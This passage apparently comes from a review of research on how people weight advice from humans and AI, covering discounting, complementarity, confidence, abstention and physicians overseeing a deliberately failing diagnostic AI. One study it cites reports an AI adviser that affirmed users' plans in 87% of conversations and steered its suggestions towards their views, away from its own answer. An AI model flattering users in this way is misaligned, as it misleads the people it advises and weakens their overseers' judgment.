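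In a later experiment, reported in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 undergraduates for the years of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. For each event, a computer then showed the participant one estimate drawn at random from 50 that other students had given, and the participant made a final estimate. Participants earned a bonus for every final estimate that was more accurate than average. The advice was slightly more accurate than the participants' own initial estimates, with a mean error of about 50 years compared with 56. Yet the mean weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 participants averaged less than 0.5, meaning they gave the advice less weight than their own estimates.

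The advice still cut their mean error from 56 years to 45. Using the true dates, Yaniv calculated that the ideal weight averaged 0.44, which is 0.17 more than people gave. Adding 0.17 to every weight would have reduced their error by only another 3–6%, which was not statistically significant. This fits the theory, in which discounting a single adviser of similar ability adds little error because the parabola is nearly flat around its lowest point.

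Discounting advice reduces accuracy more when there are several advisers. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011) had students estimate the calories in various foods and then showed them five other people's estimates. The students' final estimates were off by 76 calories on average, about the same as the 74 they would have got by averaging two opinions picked at random. Averaging all six opinions, their own and the five others, would have reduced the error to 55.

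The usual figure for the mean weight on advice, 0.2 to 0.3, may be a little low. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. The mean weight was 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested high quality. This range is narrow, and even its top is below the best weight on a much more accurate adviser, which can easily be 0.7 or 0.8. Age, gender and the individualism of the participants' culture made no difference.

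### Declining, adopting and compromising

Few individual decisions give advice the average weight. Of the 450 final estimates in Yaniv's experiment, 58% put a weight of 0.3 or less on the advice, 22% put 0.7 or more, and 20% were near the middle. Himmelstein and Budescu, whose two-stage model separates declining, adopting and compromising, found three peaks in each of three datasets, at 0, at 1 and in between. Cases in which the judge keeps the first estimate lower the mean a great deal. In the calorie experiment, students kept their exact first estimate in 52.5% of cases, even after seeing five other opinions.

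Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, applied the same kind of model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response, and full adoption was fairly rare. But the mix of responses varied widely between studies and between people, and in some studies participants declined advice more often than they compromised. A typical weight of 0.3 is therefore a poor guide to how a particular overseer will treat a particular piece of advice.

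The distinction between declining advice and compromising with it also helps explain why people discount advice. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed an experiment in which people estimated distances between European capitals and received advice that varied in its source's competence and in how far it was from their own estimate. When the advice was very close to their own estimate, people discounted it mainly by declining it, perhaps because a small correction didn't seem worth making. Their general preference for their own opinion came from the compromises, which stayed too close to the first estimate. Himmelstein and Budescu regard declining as quick and easy, and compromising as taking more effort. If they are right, getting people to pay more attention might make them decline advice less often without improving their compromises.

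Experiments with numerical estimates can't show how often people adopt yes-or-no advice that conflicts with their own view. Someone who would move 30% of the way toward an adviser's numerical estimate might reject nearly all such advice, or might adopt it in about 30% of cases.

### Why people favour their own opinion

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons behind their own estimate but not the reasons behind the adviser's. If they weight each opinion by the evidence they can call to mind, they will usually give their own more weight. People who know more about a subject should then discount advice more. Consistent with this, the more accurate half of his participants gave the advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the less accurate half.

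Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel tested this explanation by withholding the information people would reason from. They showed one group the name of each food and another group only a letter, as in "What is the calorie value of D?" The second group saw six estimates from people who had known the name of the food. Its average error was 66 calories, compared with 76 for the informed group. The uninformed group weighted the six opinions more evenly, while the informed group stayed close to their own. The uninformed group was also less confident, rating its chance of being close to the truth at 47%, compared with 56% for the informed group.

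Anchoring is another possible explanation, since people who have just typed a number may start from it and adjust too little. But in a second experiment, in which nobody gave a first estimate, the errors were almost the same as before, at 66 calories without the name of the food and 76 with it. So typing a number isn't necessary for the effect, although people may have formed a silent estimate and anchored on that. Seeing a number first isn't enough to cause the effect either, since the uninformed group in the first experiment settled on the first estimate in their list only 12% of the time. Recording a judgment before seeing advice may therefore add little to the discounting, which is mildly reassuring for procedures that require overseers to do so.

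People evidently discount advice even when they don't think they are better than the adviser, though that belief may add to discounting in other settings. Yaniv doubted that this belief explains discounting, because a general tendency to flatter oneself wouldn't explain why less knowledgeable people discount less. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Participants worked with seven artificial advisers and then estimated how often they and the advisers had been right. On average, they put their own accuracy at 55% and the advisers' at 56%, when the real figures were 46% and 45%. Although they rated themselves no higher than the advisers, they gave the advice a mean weight of only 0.36.

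People also give advice less weight the further it is from their first opinion, though this holds mostly for those who know the subject. In an experiment with 48 people, Yaniv chose advice that was on average 24, 50 or 94 years from the participant's own estimate. The more knowledgeable half gave it weights of 0.33, 0.27 and 0.17. The less knowledgeable half gave it 0.44, 0.53 and 0.49, with no clear decline. Discounting distant advice is partly sensible, because a large gap means that at least one party is badly wrong, and someone who knows the subject has grounds for thinking it is the adviser.

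People take this reasoning too far when they have several advisers. In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky gave 170 people two, four or eight opinions at a time and found that they largely ignored the opinions furthest from their own. Ignoring outliers can improve accuracy, but only if people identify them by their distance from the consensus. An overseer who measures distance from their own opinion will throw out the best advice when that opinion is the outlier.

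Distance can't be the whole explanation, because people also discount advice close to their own estimates. Yaniv's third experiment suggests that they have a default weight for advice. He generated the advice by shifting each participant's own estimate by 15 to 75 years, towards the truth half the time and away from it the other half. On average, such advice contains no information about which way to move, and it barely reduced people's errors (from 66 years to 63). Yet they gave it mean weights of between 0.23 and 0.38, much the same as for real advice in the first experiment. They gave somewhat more weight to advice that pointed the right way, presumably because they could remember something that supported it.

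### Expertise, track records and reputation

People respond to evidence about an adviser's quality, which Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, count among the most robust findings in the field. People can tell very good advice from very bad even when they know nothing about the adviser, probably because very bad estimates look implausible. They do better when they also have feedback on the adviser's past performance. If an adviser's errors look reasonable, an overseer presumably can't detect them by plausibility and has to rely on the adviser's track record.

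Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people quickly form an opinion of an adviser and then revise it unevenly, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. According to Bailey and colleagues, Yaniv and Kleinberger's explanation is that people give more weight to the risk of bad advice than to the benefit of good advice, and end up treating average advisers much like bad ones.

But some of this unevenness is rational. Suppose an adviser is either good, and right 95% of the time, or mediocre, and right 60% of the time. A mediocre adviser is eight times as likely to make an error (40% against 5%), but a good one is only about 1.6 times as likely to give a right answer, so it takes five right answers to make up for one error. When good advisers rarely err, a reputation should fall faster than it rises. To show that people overreact, an experiment would have to compare their revisions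 with a calculation like this.

Advice can also influence people in ways that the weight of advice doesn't measure. Schultze and colleagues looked at people's first estimates on later questions, made before they saw any advice on those questions. In three experiments these estimates became more accurate, especially after good advice, and participants didn't need to know how accurate the adviser was. In one experiment people estimated distances between capitals, and advice on one distance could help them with the next by giving them a better sense of scale. But someone with a poor adviser may pick up its bias. Even with a good adviser, the judge's first estimates could become less independent, which would raise the error correlation.

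Some cues influence people but are weak evidence of an adviser's accuracy. *Trust is a two way street* (2025) argues that advisers who show trust in the decision-maker are more persuasive. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, describe an experiment in which people said they would choose an adviser mainly for competence, but were more likely to seek advice from someone who had expressed positive feelings towards them. Such cues may matter more at work than in the laboratory. Their review covers 143 studies, and in the typical experiment the adviser is anonymous and has no past or future relationship with the decision-maker, and the decision takes minutes.

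### Seven artificial advisers

When people underweight a good adviser, they may not know how good the adviser is, or they may know and fail to act on it. Zonca and colleagues designed their experiments to separate these possibilities. Their 89 participants watched a cloud of dots for half a second, some of which moved in a common direction. They marked their estimate of that direction and stated the probability that it was correct, meaning within 10 degrees. They then saw an adviser's answer and confidence, gave a final estimate and learned the correct direction. Each participant did this 54 times with each of seven advisers.

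Participants knew that the advisers were computer programs. Zonca and colleagues deliberately avoided describing the programs as having intentions, goals or strategies, and told participants only that the advisers differed and performed consistently. The results therefore show how people combine two sources of information, and depend little on their opinions of AI or of other people. This makes the results a useful baseline for experiments that present the adviser as an AI.

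A program generated each adviser's answers from the participant's own record, changing one characteristic at a time:

| Adviser | Difference from the participant | Shortfall from benchmark, feedback only | Shortfall with profiles shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate | Right 20 points more often | 12 points | 10 points |
| Less accurate | Right 20 points less often | 1 (not significant) | Not significant |
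| More confident | Mean confidence 20 points higher | 3 (not significant) | Not significant |
| Less confident | Mean confidence 20 points lower | 4 points | Not significant |
| Informative confidence | Correlation of 0.7 between confidence and being right | 8 points | 6 points |
| Uninformative confidence | Correlation of 0 | 0 (not significant) | Not significant |
| Alter ego | None | 4 points | 4 points |

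The benchmark is a Bayesian model that calculates the most probable direction on every trial. It uses both answers and both confidence ratings, along with running estimates of each party's accuracy, average confidence and confidence sensitivity, which it updates after each trial using the correct answer. Unlike Yaniv's ideal weights, it doesn't benefit from hindsight, because it has only the information the participant has. But its memory and arithmetic are perfect, so even a well-trained person might not match it.

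The 46 participants who learned about the advisers only from feedback improved from 42% to 51% accuracy on average. They achieved complementarity with the five advisers who were about as accurate as they were, and the less accurate adviser did not reduce their accuracy. They improved most with the more accurate adviser, by 16 points, but still scored 6 points below that adviser. Complementarity was possible there too, since the benchmark scored 12 points above the participants and therefore 6 points above the adviser.

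Zonca and colleagues' regression estimates show that a 20-point lead in accuracy raised the weight people gave an adviser by about 0.06, compared with about 0.17 in the benchmark. People adjusted in the right direction, but only about a third as far as they should have.

### Confident advisers

People often treat confidence as a sign of accuracy, which is called the confidence heuristic. This is reasonable when they have no other information. Among Zonca and colleagues' participants, those who were 10 points more confident on average were about 5 points more accurate. The heuristic becomes a mistake when people have a track record available but still follow confidence instead.

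The more confident adviser was right no more often than the participant, and feedback showed its errors trial after trial. Even so, participants gave about 0.06 more weight to an adviser whose average confidence was 20 points higher, as much as they gave for 20 points of extra accuracy. Repeated exposure only partly reduced the influence of an overconfident adviser. The regression estimates imply that participants removed a little under half of the habitual difference in confidence, while the benchmark removed about four-fifths.

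The less confident adviser was probably the best calibrated of the set, but it lost influence because it expressed less confidence. Participants averaged 69% confidence and 46% accuracy, so an adviser with the same accuracy and 20 points less confidence would have stated about 49% confidence, close to its true chance of being right.

Poor calibration is easier to correct than a lack of confidence sensitivity. If an adviser's confidence is always 20 points too high, an overseer can subtract 20, but no similar correction is possible when an adviser's confidence is unrelated to whether the advice is right. Participants gained 11 points from the adviser with informative confidence, although that adviser was no more accurate than they were. They would have gained another 8 by matching the benchmark.

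People found it hard to tell how well an adviser's confidence tracked its accuracy. When Zonca and colleagues asked how confident each adviser had been when right and when wrong, participants' answers didn't differ significantly between the adviser whose confidence was informative and the one whose confidence was noise. They did believe the informative adviser was about 7 points more accurate than they themselves were. Measured against the benchmark, they also underused confidence on individual trials, and the shortfall was about seven times as large for the adviser's confidence as for their own. They gave too much weight to an adviser who was confident in general and too little to one who was unusually confident about the case at hand.

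### Why describing the adviser did not help

In a second experiment, with 43 people, Zonca and colleagues told participants how good each adviser was instead of leaving them to work it out. Before each set of trials, a screen showed the accuracy and average confidence of both the participant and the adviser, with a graph of how confident each had been when right and when wrong. Participants could now tell the advisers apart on every characteristic. But their mean weight on the advice was 0.35, almost the same as before, and overall their weights were no closer to the benchmark's. The only clear improvement was that they made somewhat better use of the difference in confidence when the adviser was more confident than they were.

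Zonca and colleagues conclude that people make two errors in combining information. The first is egocentric discounting, which means that people start by giving every adviser too little weight. The second is what they call a global-to-local deficit, which means that people know an adviser's general qualities but adjust too little for them on individual trials. For example, someone may know that an adviser is right 20 percentage points more often than they are, yet move only slightly further towards its answer than they would towards the answer of an equally accurate adviser. Better information about the adviser doesn't correct these errors, because they don't come from a lack of information.

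Yaniv's explanation could still hold, because a profile shows how often an adviser is right but not why it gave a particular answer, so people may still find their own impression of the dots more compelling. But the result counts against the idea that discounting is just a sensible response to not knowing how good the adviser is. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* raises another possibility, that people bring into the laboratory a caution that protects them from bad advisers elsewhere.

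The experiment also tested only one kind of help, which taught participants how to read the graph but not how to use it when taking advice. Telling them how far to adjust their answers, or letting them practise with the benchmark's answer in view, might work better than describing the adviser.

People differed widely in how well they used the same kinds of advisers. The third of participants whose weights were closest to the benchmark's gained 13 points on average, including 7 points from the less accurate adviser. The third whose weights were furthest from it gained between 0 and 2 points from most advisers and lost 4 with the less accurate one. Participants whose confidence was a better guide to when they were right also used advice better, even after Zonca and colleagues adjusted for differences in accuracy. Participants who were initially less accurate tended to be more overconfident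 and to have less informative confidence, so they often used advice poorly even though they could gain the most from it.

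## Laboratory experiments with AI advisers

Opinions about AI played little part in Zonca and colleagues' experiments. Outside such experiments, people usually have an opinion about what AI can do before they see its advice, and that opinion can raise or lower the weight they give to the same advice.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reported that statistical formulas predicted better than human experts, and the experts reacted with scepticism. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) later ran experiments on this distrust, which they called algorithm aversion. Their participants chose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's. Those who had seen the algorithm make errors chose it less often, even though it was more accurate on average.

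Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that later papers often cite this result as evidence that people dislike algorithms in general, even though participants in the control conditions chose the algorithm more often than the human. In their own experiments, they found a preference for algorithmic advice. In one, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds (the correct answer was 164) and guessed again. People who thought the estimate came from an algorithm gave it a mean weight of 0.45 in their second guess, compared with 0.30 for those who thought it came from other people. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm only averaged 415 people's guesses. An average of that many guesses is usually far more accurate than a single guess, so even the higher weight was probably too low.

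These results are compatible because Dietvorst and colleagues measured reactions to an algorithm's errors, while Logg and colleagues measured reactions to a label before any feedback. *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller) combined the two in an experiment in which 87 people forecast river levels over ten rounds. The first piece of advice was so bad that participants who followed it lost 30% of their tokens, and the rest was good. People did not turn away from the algorithm more sharply than from a human expert, and their use of the algorithm's advice grew faster in later rounds. The sample was small, so the experiment may have missed a modest aversion effect.

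*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025) pooled 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. People preferred AI to humans when they thought it was more capable and the task did not require attention to someone's individual circumstances (d = 0.27, where d is the difference in standard deviations). When either condition was missing, they preferred humans (d = −0.50). MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives stock forecasting as an example of a task where people prefer AI. For skin cancer diagnosis, patients often want a human doctor even if the AI is more accurate.

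This rule predicts averages much better than it predicts single studies. In one supplementary analysis to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, the 80% prediction interval for the tasks most favourable to AI ran from −0.26 to 0.66, so a new study of such a task could easily find aversion.

A separate meta-analysis, summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, found that people prefer human advice when they have to act on it, but rate human and AI advice about equally when they only evaluate it. The preference for humans was weaker when the decision had little personal relevance. Overseers act on advice, but seldom about their own lives, so someone checking whether a chatbot's sentence is true is more likely to welcome an AI's advice than a patient is. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI's role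 matters too. People considering everyday dilemmas refused all the AI advisers on offer 12% of the time when the AI would only be consulted, and 38% of the time when it would act for them.

People also don't necessarily follow an adviser they like. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some received no advice. People rated the AI as much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, by more than 0.9 standard deviations on each scale. Yet average donations did not differ significantly between the groups, at £26 after talking to the AI, £28 after talking to a person and £30 with no advice.

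One reason may be that the AI adapted to the people it advised. When advisers suggested an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged about £37 and the humans' about £36. But when the researchers asked the model the donation question directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. The AI also affirmed the person's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. An adviser like this is less useful to an overseer than its ratings suggest, because the more its advice moves towards the overseer's first opinion, the more their errors correlate.

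### Do people and AI beat the better of the two?

Whether people lean toward or away from AI advice, the central test is complementarity, meaning whether people and AI together do better than either alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched for experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and reported 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. The results below use Hedges' g, which, like d, expresses a difference in standard deviations, with positive values favouring the team.

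| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better member | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Same, people better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, the experiments found augmentation without complementarity. People did much better with AI advice than without it, but the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

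In decision tasks, participants chose from a fixed set of options, as most overseers do. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the average gain in creation tasks came from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks let people supply the ideas while the AI fills in routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show whether that works better (g = 0.22, interval −0.42 to 0.87).

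The largest difference was between tasks where people were stronger and tasks where the AI was. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They cite a case where the same experimental design produced opposite results on two tasks. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. On classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Switching to the AI's answer at random could not have raised the bird score above 81%, so these participants must have had some idea of when the AI was right.

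For numerical estimates, however, egocentric discounting alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose people always give the AI a weight of 0.3, and the two sets of errors are unrelated. In the earlier example, where the person's typical error was 10 and the AI's was 6, this gave an error of 7.2, worse than the AI alone. Swapping the two errors gives 5.2, better than either alone. The low weight happened to suit the people in the second case, who used the advice no more skilfully than those in the first. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues that fits this account, which found that people relied too much on algorithms when their own insights were more valuable and too little when those insights were less valuable.

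### What the pooled experiments leave open

The newest of these experiments appeared in June 2023, so they are limited evidence of how people use today's language models. AI has become much stronger since then and probably now outperforms its human partner on more tasks, which is the situation where teams lost accuracy. But an assistant that can answer questions and quote evidence gives people more information than a bare prediction does. The pooled results can't show which of these changes matters more.

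The average is also a poor forecast for any particular system. Nearly 98% of the variation between effect sizes reflected real differences between experiments rather than sampling error, and the factors in the table explain only some of it. Whether the AI showed its confidence or explained its answer made no significant difference. But the experiments being compared also differed in many other ways, so a well-designed display might still help.

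According to the reviewers' reports, which Nature Human Behaviour published as *Peer Review Information*, the first version of the paper covered only 25 papers, all from 2021, and added new experiments on writing web pages with GPT-3, an early language model. One reviewer objected to the single year and the single task. In response, Vaccaro and colleagues extended the search to four years and dropped the GPT-3 experiments. Another reviewer pointed out that earlier papers had already reported a lack of complementarity, and asked what distinguished the studies that did find it. The published version includes such an analysis.

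The third reviewer's objection matters most for oversight. Organisations often keep people involved because they fear rare, serious errors, and average performance may not reflect how well people catch these. Suppose an AI agent proposes 1,000 actions, five of them dangerous. A monitoring AI that approves everything is right 99.5% of the time. A person working with it might stop four of the dangerous actions but also wrongly block 20 harmless ones, which lowers accuracy to 97.9%. By the measure in the table, the person has made the result worse, but most organisations would prefer to have the person involved. Vaccaro and colleagues partly accept this point in the published paper. They limit their conclusion to the aspects of performance that the experiments measured, and they agree that augmentation is a useful measure where safety rules out full automation.

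### How confident an AI seems

Many AI systems do not show how confident they are, so people have to guess. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments on how people make that guess. In the first, participants watched a robot and another person decide which of two noisy images contained a faint pattern. The same process generated both sets of choices, so the robot and the person were equally accurate and fast. Participants still rated the robot's confidence at 54 out of 100 and the person's at 46. The gap was smaller for general knowledge questions (63 against 59), and there was no overall gap when the task was to name the emotion on a face.

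Beliefs about accuracy seem to be at least part of the cause. In the last experiment, participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both were then right about 65% of the time, but participants still rated the one with the better record as more confident (59 against 55). An AI with a good reputation may therefore seem confident even on cases where it is close to guessing.

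People also treated a fast answer as a confident one, more so for the robot than for the person. A language model's speed depends on things like the length of its answer and the load on its servers, so speed is probably a poor clue to whether the answer is right.

In another of the experiments, 52 people made their own choice, saw an adviser's choice and could then switch. When the adviser disagreed with them, the odds that they switched were about four times as high if they thought it was an algorithm rather than a person. Participants saw no confidence ratings, and Colombatto and Fleming did not ask them to guess the adviser's confidence. Participants may therefore have deferred more to the algorithm because they thought it was more accurate, whatever confidence they attributed to it.

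An AI's stated confidence may mislead. Colombatto and Fleming cite evidence that some language models report confidence that does not track their accuracy, and that some report more confidence as tasks get harder, whereas people usually become less confident. Language models also tend not to say when they don't know something.

An overseer can compare an AI's confidence number with their own chance of being right, and correct it if the AI is consistently overconfident. Words are vaguer, which makes this harder, but people may notice them more. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that first-person expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure", can reduce over-reliance when people look up information. As with numbers, this improves decisions only if the AI expresses doubt more often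 when wrong than when right.

### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

An AI can also abstain from advising on some cases, which in principle can make an overseer's task much easier. In the earlier example of 100 sentences, the best policy gave 84 right answers, but the rater had to check the AI's confidence in each disagreement. If the AI abstained whenever its confidence was low, the rater could also get 84 right by following all the advice it gave.

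That works only if people still accept the remaining advice, which Wolczynski and colleagues tested with 455 people making eight financial decisions. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. For one group, the AI replied "No advice available" on two decisions in the middle of the experiment. For the other, it always gave advice. Both groups then received the same kind of advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers counted how often people switched to the AI's recommendation:

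| How participants rated their own financial expertise | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| High (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Lower (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention raised acceptance among people who considered themselves experts. Acceptance fell among the others, but not by a statistically significant amount. The difference between the two groups was significant. The two effects roughly cancel out across the whole sample, so the average alone would have shown almost no effect. People's self-rated expertise predicted who responded well to abstention, but their actual accuracy did not.

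Wolczynski and colleagues argue that abstention spares self-rated experts the effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's advice with their own opinion. These participants reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained, but the researchers estimate that this raised acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, out of a total difference of 15. The AI that always gave advice may also have become annoying. On the decisions where the other AI abstained, it recommended a different option even to people who had already made a good choice. The researchers found no sign that people who met more disagreement accepted less advice later, though with so few experts they could easily have missed such an effect.

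The AI in this experiment abstained at random, and all its advice was sound. This design isolates how people react to abstention, but leaves out the main reason for abstaining, which is to withhold bad advice. It also means that accepting more of the advice could never do harm. With a real adviser, people who accept more advice could also accept more wrong answers, unless the AI abstains on the cases it is likely to get wrong.

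### When the AI is almost always wrong

Overseers can also abstain by saying they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice makes this less likely. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers picked questions that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

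In the first experiment, people with access to the AI could send it each question. The later experiments used answers that the model had given in the first. In the last one, these appeared automatically. Some participants in the last three experiments also earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the share of questions on which people declined to answer or answered correctly:

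| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no incentive | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, incentive | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no incentive | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, incentive | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no incentive | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, incentive | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

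With the AI available, people almost stopped saying "I don't know". Without incentives, the overall share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%, so wrong answers from the AI replaced not only "I don't know" but also answers that people would have got right. In Marcoccia and colleagues' second experiment, confidence among people without incentives rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

Incentives helped a little. In the third experiment, where a reminder of the payment rule appeared with every question, participants with incentives asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those without. They also declined more often and got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of incentives on declining, but found no significant evidence of this. Even with incentives, access to the AI increased losses: under the payment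 rule, the average participant in that experiment would have lost about 3 cents without the AI and 36 cents with it.

These people seem to have done the opposite of discounting advice. One likely reason is that they often had no opinion to defend and were not asked for an answer before they saw the advice. That would fit Yaniv's finding that people who know less about a subject discount advice less. The low weights from the three-step experiment may therefore not apply to overseers who see the AI's answer first.

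### Why wrong advice can't reveal the best weight

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the AI was unreliable. But participants did not know that the researchers had chosen questions the AI would get wrong. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, often answered all but the hardest of these questions correctly. Someone used to such models could reasonably expect good advice and would have little reason to say "I don't know". The experiments show what happens when people expect good advice and don't get it, but they don't establish whether it was unreasonable to expect it.

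In an experiment where the advice is always wrong, the best weight on it is zero, and any reliance counts as a mistake. In Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment, the advice was always sound, so rejecting it could never improve a decision. The researchers' choice of advice fixed the ideal response in both experiments. In practice, the best weight depends on how often the advice is right, which neither experiment varied.

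If people follow right advice about as readily as wrong advice, they would give the correct answer 85% of the time when the AI is right. As a rough estimate from the overall accuracy figures without incentives, access to the AI would then improve accuracy if the AI were right on more than about 24% of the questions. If each wrong answer cost as much as a right one earned, as under the payment rule, the threshold would be about 40%, based on the third experiment's figures. Many AI advisers are right far more often than that. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually correct.

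Experiments with wrong advice are still useful because they measure how much damage an adviser can do when it fails, which an overseer needs to know to decide how much protection to build in. But to find the best weight to give advice, an experiment must mix right and wrong advice in realistic proportions and include the clues an overseer would normally have for telling them apart.

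## Trials with professionals whose AI adviser was wrong or arbitrary

Professionals can often check an AI's advice against evidence they know how to read, unlike people answering questions about film details. To test how much this protects them from bad advice, researchers gave physicians and pathologists advice that was sometimes wrong, and gave data analysts advice whose direction depended on a coin toss.

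### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. Eighteen were medical students in their final year, and the rest were physicians ranging from residents to senior specialists. The instructions said that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation tests. But the researchers had edited its recommendations so that it became less reliable with each block of ten sounds:

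| Block | AI's accuracy | AI's errors | Accuracy of people with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 false alarm | 81%, below the AI's |
| 2 | 60% | 3 false alarms, 1 missed abnormality | Above the AI's, below unassisted |
| 3 | 50% | 3 false alarms, 2 missed abnormalities | Above the AI's, below unassisted |
| 4 | 0% | 5 false alarms, 5 missed abnormalities | 58%, above the AI's, below unassisted |

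The unassisted figures come from half of the participants, who gave an answer before they saw the AI's. Their unassisted accuracy did not change significantly from block to block, so harder sounds don't explain the decline. In the first block, participants using the AI did worse than it would have done alone, and in the later blocks they did worse than they would have done without it.

In the last block, the picture on the screen came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra sign that something was wrong. Yet after the experiment only six of the 48 participants mentioned falling reliability unprompted. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 reported the decline.

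The procedure did not show participants the correct answers, so their main clue was how often the AI disagreed with them. Suppose a physician working alone is right on 75% of sounds and makes errors unrelated to the AI's. An AI with the advertised 96% accuracy would disagree with this physician on about 2.7 of every ten sounds and be right in 89% of those disagreements, so following it would be sensible. The actual AI would disagree on about 3 of every ten sounds in the first block, 4.5 in the second, 5 in the third and 7.5 in the last. The rise from 3 to 5 could easily look like chance. The disagreement in the last block is harder to attribute to chance, because an AI with 96% accuracy would contradict this physician on seven or more of ten sounds less than 1% of the time.

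Schlicker and colleagues expected that answering before seeing the AI's advice, a form of cognitive forcing, would help. But in the last block, participants who answered first averaged 52%, while those who saw the advice first averaged 65%. The spread of scores implies a standard error of about 7 points on this gap, so it could be due to chance. Across all four blocks, the two groups did about equally well. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that forcing gave no protection than that it did harm.

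The AI was always wrong in the last block, so it contradicted participants only when their first answer was right. If those who answered before seeing its advice were 75% accurate alone, their final score of 52% means that they gave up about three in ten of their right answers when the AI disagreed and kept the rest.

The physicians may have blamed themselves for the disagreements. Their confidence in their first answers had fallen significantly by the third block, although their accuracy had not, while their trust in the AI fell significantly only by the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led physicians to question their own judgment rather than the AI. But over the whole experiment, trust fell almost as much as final confidence did. Final confidence fell from 3.39 to 3.04 on a five-point scale, and trust fell from 3.40 to 3.03. Participants also rated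 their confidence after every sound but their trust only after every fifth, so a real fall in trust would take longer to reach statistical significance.

### Advice before or after a first judgment

Asking for a first judgment had somewhat better results in a study of members of the public. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs. In the third experiment, 86 people each completed one block without advice, one with the AI's verdict on screen from the start, and one in which they answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them. In the two blocks with advice, they made these errors, as a share of all their decisions:

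| Final answer | Advice from the start | Own answer first, advice only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, when the AI was right | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Wrong, when the AI was wrong too | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| All errors | 7.7% | 6.8% |

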